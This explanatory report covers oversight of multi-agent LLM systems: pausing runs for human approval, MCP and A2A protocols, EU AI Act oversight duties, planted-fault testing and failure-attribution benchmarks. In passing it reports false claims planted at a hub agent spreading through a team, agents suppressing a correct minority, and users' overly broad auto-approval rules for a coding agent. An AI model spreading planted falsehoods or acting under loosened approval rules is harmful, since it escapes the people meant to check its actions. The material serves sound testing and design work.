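All this evidence comes from the company that makes the agent, and the results on command approval support a change it was making to its product. The evidence also concerns a person supervising a single coding agent, which is easier than deciding between two agents that both have plausible reasons.

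### How agent software waits for an answer

While a person decides, the software has to store the run so it can continue later. In LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, a step can call the "interrupt" function. The program then saves the run's state under an identifier and waits. When the answer arrives with the same identifier, the run continues from the saved state.

When the program resumes, it runs the whole step again from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. If one step both emails the customer about the delay and asks the manager to decide, the customer gets a second email when the manager answers. LangChain therefore advises putting such actions after the pause or in a separate step. It also advises rereading outside records after a long wait, since a colleague may have refunded the customer by phone in the meantime.

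When several branches of a run pause at once and one call restarts them all, each answer has to include the identifier of its question. Otherwise the manager's answer "A" about the coffee machine could settle another dispute. LangGraph also waits indefinitely for an answer, so a designer has to build the 5 p.m. deadline and the default separately.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), from the version dated July 28, 2026, specifies how a tool's server can ask the user for information. The application can show a form with simple fields, such as text, numbers, yes-or-no boxes and lists of options, or send the user to a web page. The server must use the web page for passwords and payment credentials. The form could list the manager's three options, but both agents' evidence would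 have to go in the accompanying message.

The user can accept, decline or cancel, and closing the window without choosing counts as cancelling. A designer should distinguish cancelling from declining. If the manager closes the request to take a phone call, the system should ask again later rather than refuse the refund.

The July version also changed how the server asks the user a question. The server used to send its own request to the application while it was still working on the application's request. Now it replies with the status "input_required" and a list of what it needs, and the application asks the user and then sends the original request again with the answer. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) also lets the server include saved state, which the application returns unchanged. The server should tie that state to the authenticated user, the original request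 and a short expiry time, so that nobody can reuse one person's approval for a different action.

These precautions don't stop somebody from using the same approval twice. For a one-time action such as a refund, the server has to check separately that it hasn't already paid. The short expiry is also a problem with an overnight deadline, because the server will reject the manager's answer the next morning if the state has expired. The expiry therefore has to be later than the deadline.

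The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers messages between agents that may come from different companies. Under version 1.0.0 of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent that needs an answer puts its task into an "input-required" state. The other side continues the task by sending a new message with the same task identifier. When a task enters this state, the agent framework AG2 prompts a local person and then continues with the reply, as AG2's *Advanced* explains.

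### Who may rule, and how a ruling becomes a rule

Approving a payment and interpreting the terms are separate powers. The shop sends refunds over $150 to a person, so the $200 refund needs approval in any case, and a support supervisor may be allowed to give it. But deciding when the 30 days begin affects every customer, so whoever is responsible for the terms should decide that. The supervisor could choose only option C.

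Software won't make this distinction unless a designer builds it in. An MCP question goes to the person using the application, and in a customer support chat that could be the customer. In AG2's example, the prompt goes to whoever is at the terminal. A2A has an "auth-required" state for tasks that need permission, and the request can pass from agent to agent until it reaches someone who can decide. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the specification doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. The shop has to define these terms itself, for example as "one payment of up to $200, to this customer, by June 7".

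The ruling then has to reach every agent that handles refunds. Under A2A, all clients with an open connection to a task receive the same updates in the same order, but a client that disconnects and reconnects may miss some. The specification warns developers not to rely on messages for critical information. A safer method is to store the ruling in a shared record and require agents to read it before they act, with a version check like the one for shared files. Then, if the policy agent misses the announcement and proposes a refusal under the old rules, the refund program sends the proposal back.

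The shop also has to decide which cases the ruling covers. The record for option A might read: "Version 4, June 6. The 30-day period starts on the day of delivery. Decided by the shop manager. Applies to shipped goods under the current terms. Does not cover goods collected in the shop. Review when the terms change." The orchestrator can draft this text, but the manager should confirm the wording, because agents will apply the rule as written. Someone should also decide what to do about customers the shop has already refused under the other reading.

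Rules based on single approvals easily become too broad. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written at least one rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any command that begins with the name of a programming language, which in practice permits almost anything. The same mistake with refunds would be to approve one for a customer who had owned a coffee machine for 26 days and record the rule as "approve refunds for coffee machines".

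Anthropic handles this in two ways that a designer could copy. The automatic setting ignores the very broad rules while it is on. The classifier should also never approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to take such an action has to leave the automatic setting or run the command personally.

A precedent can settle many requests at once. If 20 of the day's 60 requests depend on when the 30 days begin, answering that question once cuts the review from 60 requests to 41, or from six hours to about four. A bad precedent spreads just as efficiently, as false claims planted at a hub did in Xie and colleagues' tests. The shop has a chance to notice a bad rule if it sets a review date or has a manager reread a few of the refunds decided under each new rule.

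### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An ordinary refund assistant would probably fall outside this requirement. The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

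Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness may not help much after dozens of prompts in a day. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which would rule out sending questions to whoever happens to be at the terminal.

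Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Anthropic opposes such a requirement, arguing that it would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its results on approval prompts support it.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Separate review matters because a second reviewer who sees the first one's approval may just repeat it, as agents do when they read each other's answers.

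## Testing the procedure and tracing its failures

The shop can test its refund procedure before any customer depends on it. Testers write 100 cases that each contain a conflict and 100 that contain none. For each conflict, they note in advance the right outcome and whether the agents can reach it from the records or need a person to decide.

### Measures for 100 planted conflicts

Suppose the records are enough to settle 85 of the 100 conflicts and the other 15 need a person. The team notices 80 of the 100. The orchestrator rules on 60 of those and escalates the other 20, and the person decides 19 of them correctly.

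| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted conflicts detected | 80 of 100 |
| Orchestrator's rulings that were correct | 51 of 60 |
| Conflicts settled correctly by the orchestrator or the person | 70 of 100 |
| Correct minority answers lost | 9 of the 30 conflicts in which an outnumbered agent started out right |
| Needed escalations made | 12 of 15 |
| Needless escalations | 8 of 20 |
| Rulings reopened | 5 of 60 |
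| Extra tokens per correct settlement | 1.4 million / 70 = 20,000 |
| Median time to a decision | 40 seconds for the orchestrator, 3 hours for the person |

The shop could report a success rate of 85% for the orchestrator's rulings, 88% for the detected conflicts, or 70% for all the planted conflicts. The 70% figure is the most useful because it includes the 20 conflicts that nobody noticed. Some of those may have ended well by luck, so testers should count them separately.

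Of the 15 conflicts that needed a person, the team missed one and the orchestrator ruled on two that it should have escalated. The orchestrator could raise its 85% by escalating every hard case, but it would then escalate more cases needlessly. Testers should also record whether the second ruling in a reopened dispute was better than the first, since reopening a dispute is not a fault in itself.

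The 100 ordinary cases measure false alarms. Suppose the team reports a conflict in 12 of them. Half of the test cases contain a conflict, but in daily use the share may be closer to 15%. Out of 1,000 tasks, the team would then report 120 of the 150 real conflicts and raise 102 false alarms, so nearly half of its reports would be wrong.

### Comparing like with like

These numbers don't show whether the shop needs an arbiter at all. To find out, testers can run the same cases with a single agent, with a plain vote, with the team but no arbiter, and with the full procedure. The team without an arbiter needs some rule for settling open disputes, such as a fixed priority, because any arbiter would look good if every open dispute counted as a failure.

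All four should use the same models and the same total token budget, counting every agent's tokens, including the arbiter's. If the full procedure uses 60,000 tokens per case and a single agent normally uses 10,000, the single agent should also get 60,000, which it could use to answer six times and take the most common answer. Matching budgets is easy to get wrong, as the doubts about Kim and colleagues' matched budgets show.

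A small difference in accuracy can also be due to chance. Suppose the full procedure settles 81 of 100 cases correctly and the vote settles 75. If the procedure alone was right in 10 cases and the vote alone in 4, only those 14 cases help to tell which is better. Two equally good methods would split 14 such cases at least this unevenly about 18% of the time, so the shop should run a larger test before it pays for an arbiter.

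### Better coordination or more information

A comparison can match the models and budgets and still be unfair. If the arbiter opens the delivery record and the voting agents never see it, the arbiter may win because it has more information and not because of the way the agents work together. Differences in tools, retrieved documents or transcript length can have the same effect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that most published comparisons have this problem.

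They credit this argument to Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. The current version of that paper splits a planner's chance of failure into two parts:

risk = V(H) + e(H)

Here H is everything the planner has read, V(H) is the lowest failure rate anyone could achieve using H, and e(H) is the added failure rate from using H badly. More discussion or a second review can reduce e(H), but only new information can reduce V(H).

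Suppose the shop counts the 30 days from delivery, and 40% of the customers who paid more than 30 days ago received their goods within the last 30 days. A team that sees only payment records can do no better than refuse them all, which is wrong 40% of the time. If the team is currently wrong 50% of the time, better arbitration alone could therefore reduce its error rate by at most ten percentage points. If a new arbiter also reads the delivery records and the error rate falls to 5%, at least 35 of the 45 points came from access to those records.

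Designs that use messages of equal length do not necessarily give the coordinator equally useful information. Ao and colleagues describe a service centre with 12 appointments and room for 11, so it needs one outside provider. A specialist could report, with a single yes or no, either whether one named provider is free or whether any provider is free. A yes to the first question completes the plan, but after a yes to the second, the coordinator knows only that a record is worth opening. Ao and colleagues prove that choosing reports to complete as many plans as possible immediately can greatly increase the work needed to complete the rest. A fair test should therefore include the work of going back to the records.

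Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say they know of no published study of language-model teams that meets their standard. This claim seems too strong. When Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting, the agents ran on the same model and answered the same questions, so neither method had outside facts that the other lacked. But the criticism applies to many comparisons between a single agent and a team of specialists with their own tools.

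### Five designs with the same information

To test their method, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All the questions resolved after the model's training data ended. Every design had the same market details and price history, and none could search the web.

The forecasts were scored with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

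| Design | Brier score | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages in sequence | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Average of three independent agents | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Agents revise until they agree | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |
| Market price | 0.152 | – | – |

No design beat the market price, and none of the ten differences between pairs of designs was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.075). On the questions that every design completed, the orchestrator and the simple average scored almost the same, although the orchestrator cost three times as much. The paper estimates that about 500 questions would be enough to confirm that forcing agents to agree does worse than the other designs.

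Before the experiment, they had also predicted what kind of error each design would make. For this they split the score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities were from actual frequencies. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't. The researchers expected the orchestrator to be well calibrated, but its calibration error was the second highest of the five. The paper counts three of its five predictions as upheld, though one of those was only partly right.

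In one case, agents forecast whether oil would reach $100 in April, which it did. The three designs without peer discussion gave this a 55–85% chance. The debating agents ended at 12%, and the agents that had to agree ended at 15%. The paper presents this as the suppression of a correct minority, but final forecasts can't show what each agent believed before the discussion.

The experiment controls information much better than it controls effort. The design that used the most tokens used 3.7 times as many as the one that used the fewest, because the researchers treated token use as a property of each design. The paper also reports that no design reached the safety limit of 12,000 tokens per question, although every design averaged more than 15,000. The experiment had no single-agent baseline. With web search off, the agents had little evidence to add to the market price, so the test provides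 little information about disputes that a document could settle.

### Planting faults

Ordinary test cases may never trigger the failures that matter most, so testers have to cause them. These five would suit the refund system:

| Fault | How to plant it | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instructions | Tell the support agent to count from delivery and the policy agent to count from payment | Report that the instructions differ and ask the shop |
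| Outdated state | Give the policy agent version 3 of the refund rule after the shop has issued version 4 | Notice the mismatch before refusing anyone |
| Wrong but confident agent | Have one agent report a false delivery date with 99% confidence | Open the delivery record |
| Missing worker | Block the support agent's replies | Reassign the work or report the gap, without treating silence as agreement |
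| Absent human | Leave a request unanswered until after its deadline | Apply the agreed default and contact the deputy |

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a practical way to plant faults in a system of agents. Small programs called interceptors sit between each agent and its tools, its model or the other agents. A setting specifies where the interceptor acts, on which input or call, and what it changes. The agents' own code stays the same, so testers can plant the same fault at the same point in different systems.

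The benchmark's faults include failed tools, timeouts between agents, replies delayed by about 15 seconds, repeated tool calls and tasks sent to the wrong agent. A timeout should be easy to find because it leaves an explicit error in the trace, but a late reply may leave none. A late reply also tests whether the orchestrator mistakes a slow worker for a missing one. The interceptor records each fault in a separate file that the detector cannot access, so the detector can't score well by finding the label.

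Testers should run each case several times with and without the fault, because a single failed run can't show whether the team would have failed anyway. If the team fails in 20% of runs without the fault and 50% with it, the fault accounts for about 30 percentage points of the failure rate.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

When the cause of a failure is not known in advance, someone has to find it in the trace, a task researchers call failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive error, as in *AgentForesight*. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that correcting any one of several steps may be enough to save a run, and that benchmarks treat the earliest such step as the decisive error by convention.

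Suppose the shop has ruled that the 30 days start at delivery. At step 3 the policy agent reads the old rule and recommends a refusal. At step 7 the orchestrator accepts the recommendation without checking the rule's version, and at step 9 the system refuses the refund. Correcting either step 3 or step 7 would have prevented the refusal. The convention attributes the failure to the policy agent, although a version check at step 7 might be the better repair because it would catch the same mistake from any agent.

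The first benchmark for this task was Who&When, from 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes it as a set of 184 logs of failed runs on general-assistant tasks. Of these, 126 came from 126 automatically designed teams and 58 from Magentic-One, one of the systems in Cemri and colleagues' study. Human experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step over several rounds of discussion.

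The benchmark includes three ways to prompt a language model to find the error in a log. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it judges each step in order. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error and repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains, so a log of 128 steps takes seven decisions. In the original tests, the best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

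*AgenTracer* reports that even reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate at tracing failures. It describes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on data made by replaying failed runs with changes and planting faults in other runs. On Who&When, this model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%.

### Fuller traces and known causes

The low scores may be partly due to missing evidence. If a log contains only what agents wrote, a reader can't tell whether the policy agent misread the new rule or never received it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces TraceElephant, a set of 380 complete traces, 220 of them failures. The traces come from two multi-agent systems and a single coding agent, and include each agent's inputs and context as well as its output. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), the full traces improved attribution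 by up to 76.5%. If that gain is relative, it would raise a score of 20% to about 35%.

Another difficulty is that human labels are opinions about what would have happened. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this by planting errors in successful runs, as *AgentForesight* did for part of its training data. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs that fail after an error is planted, so the responsible agent and step are known. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 types of error.

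These labels are much more reliable than a reader's guess, but agents don't always repeat a success. If a replayed run would have failed 20% of the time without an injected error, even a harmless change would appear to cause a failure in one case in five. Repeating the run without the change would measure that failure rate. Injected errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

These tests also differ from daily use. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that evaluation on *Who&When Pro* begins with a run that has already failed, so it does not measure false alarms. A method that always names a culprit could therefore do well. Yet most successful debates in the study of communication failures also contained errors, so a tracer can usually find something to blame even when a run succeeds.

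An agent can fail a task because the task itself is defective, for example because its test is broken. *Verifying the Verifiers* separates these failures from the agent's own errors. People who labelled failed software tasks agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.929). The best automated judge, which ran on GPT-5.2 Codex and could execute code, reached 0.833 agreement with them. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's errors to the task.

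### Several valid causes

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that each failure has a single cause. If one expert thinks an agent should have searched the web first and another thinks it was reasonable to write code first, they will blame different steps.

For the MP-Bench benchmark, three experts separately marked every step they considered harmful in 289 logs, which took about 346 hours. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%.

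This is good evidence that one label per failure omits information, but it doesn't prove that every marked step was a valid cause. The experts never had to say whether they accepted each other's marks, so some differences may be oversights. Cemri and colleagues' annotators reached high agreement only after hours of discussion.

MP-Bench tests how well a model ranks the harmful steps. It scores the ranking by nDCG, which is higher when the steps that most experts marked are nearer the top, and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The first group of runs below averaged 33 steps and the second averaged 8.

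| Method | Magentic-One | Automatically designed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 combined | 0.49 | 0.82 |

MP-Bench changed the logs, the labels and the scoring together, so its results don't establish the paper's conclusion that models looked bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks allowed only one right answer. Its scoring is also much more lenient than accuracy. If all three experts mark step 1 and two mark step 3, a model that ranks step 3 first and step 1 second still scores 0.91 under the linear version of nDCG, although a test of the single decisive step could give it zero.

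The paper's practical advice has mixed support. Combining models from different companies gave better rankings than sampling one model three times. But the advice to avoid fully deterministic output is supported mostly by results from one small model, since the others barely changed. The paper also says every model did substantially better than random, but o3-mini did slightly worse than random on the shorter runs under linear scoring.

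Current models can help designers decide which steps to read first, especially in short runs, but they are not reliable enough to assign blame alone. Most of the models in these results date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but designers should measure that on faults they plant themselves. Traces from the five tests above have known causes, so they can be used to test the tracer as well as the agents.

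### What to log for a review

A person reviewing a ruling has to see what each agent knew when it acted. The final messages aren't enough, because they may leave out a record an agent read or an answer it abandoned.

| What to log | Example from the refund case |
|---|---|
| Everything each agent read, with version numbers | The policy agent read the payment record and version 3 of the rule |
| Each agent's first answer, before it saw the others' | Support: pay. Policy: refuse |
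| What revealed the conflict, and when | The recommendations differed at 10:02 |
| The evidence that the arbiter opened itself | The payment and delivery records |
| The ruling, its reason and the arbiter's authority | Pay, under version 4, within the $150 limit or with a named person's approval |
| The estimated chance of being right and the threshold for escalating | 85%, against a threshold of 91% |
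| Which agents received the ruling | Support confirmed version 4, policy did not |
| Any reopening, with the new evidence | None |
| The models, prompts, tools and settings | Enough detail to run the case again |

*TelemetrySuffBench* examines whether a log distinguishes a fault's origin from its activation, its first visible effect, its later symptoms and the final failure. For example, a fault might originate on Monday, when a rule update fails to reach the policy agent. It becomes active on Thursday, when the agent first uses the old rule, and visible when the agent recommends a refusal. If the log starts with that recommendation, a reviewer will probably blame the agent's reasoning and leave the failed update unfixed.

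*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the test and its environment before blaming an agent. A reviewer can rerun a case with one component changed and see whether the failure follows that component. The record should keep a model's proposed cause separate from the cause a person has signed off on. A person should still sign off when several models propose the same cause, since the models may share the same mistake. If the log isn't enough to determine the cause, the reviewer should leave the entry unresolved and note what is missing, such as "no record of which version of the rule the orchestrator read".
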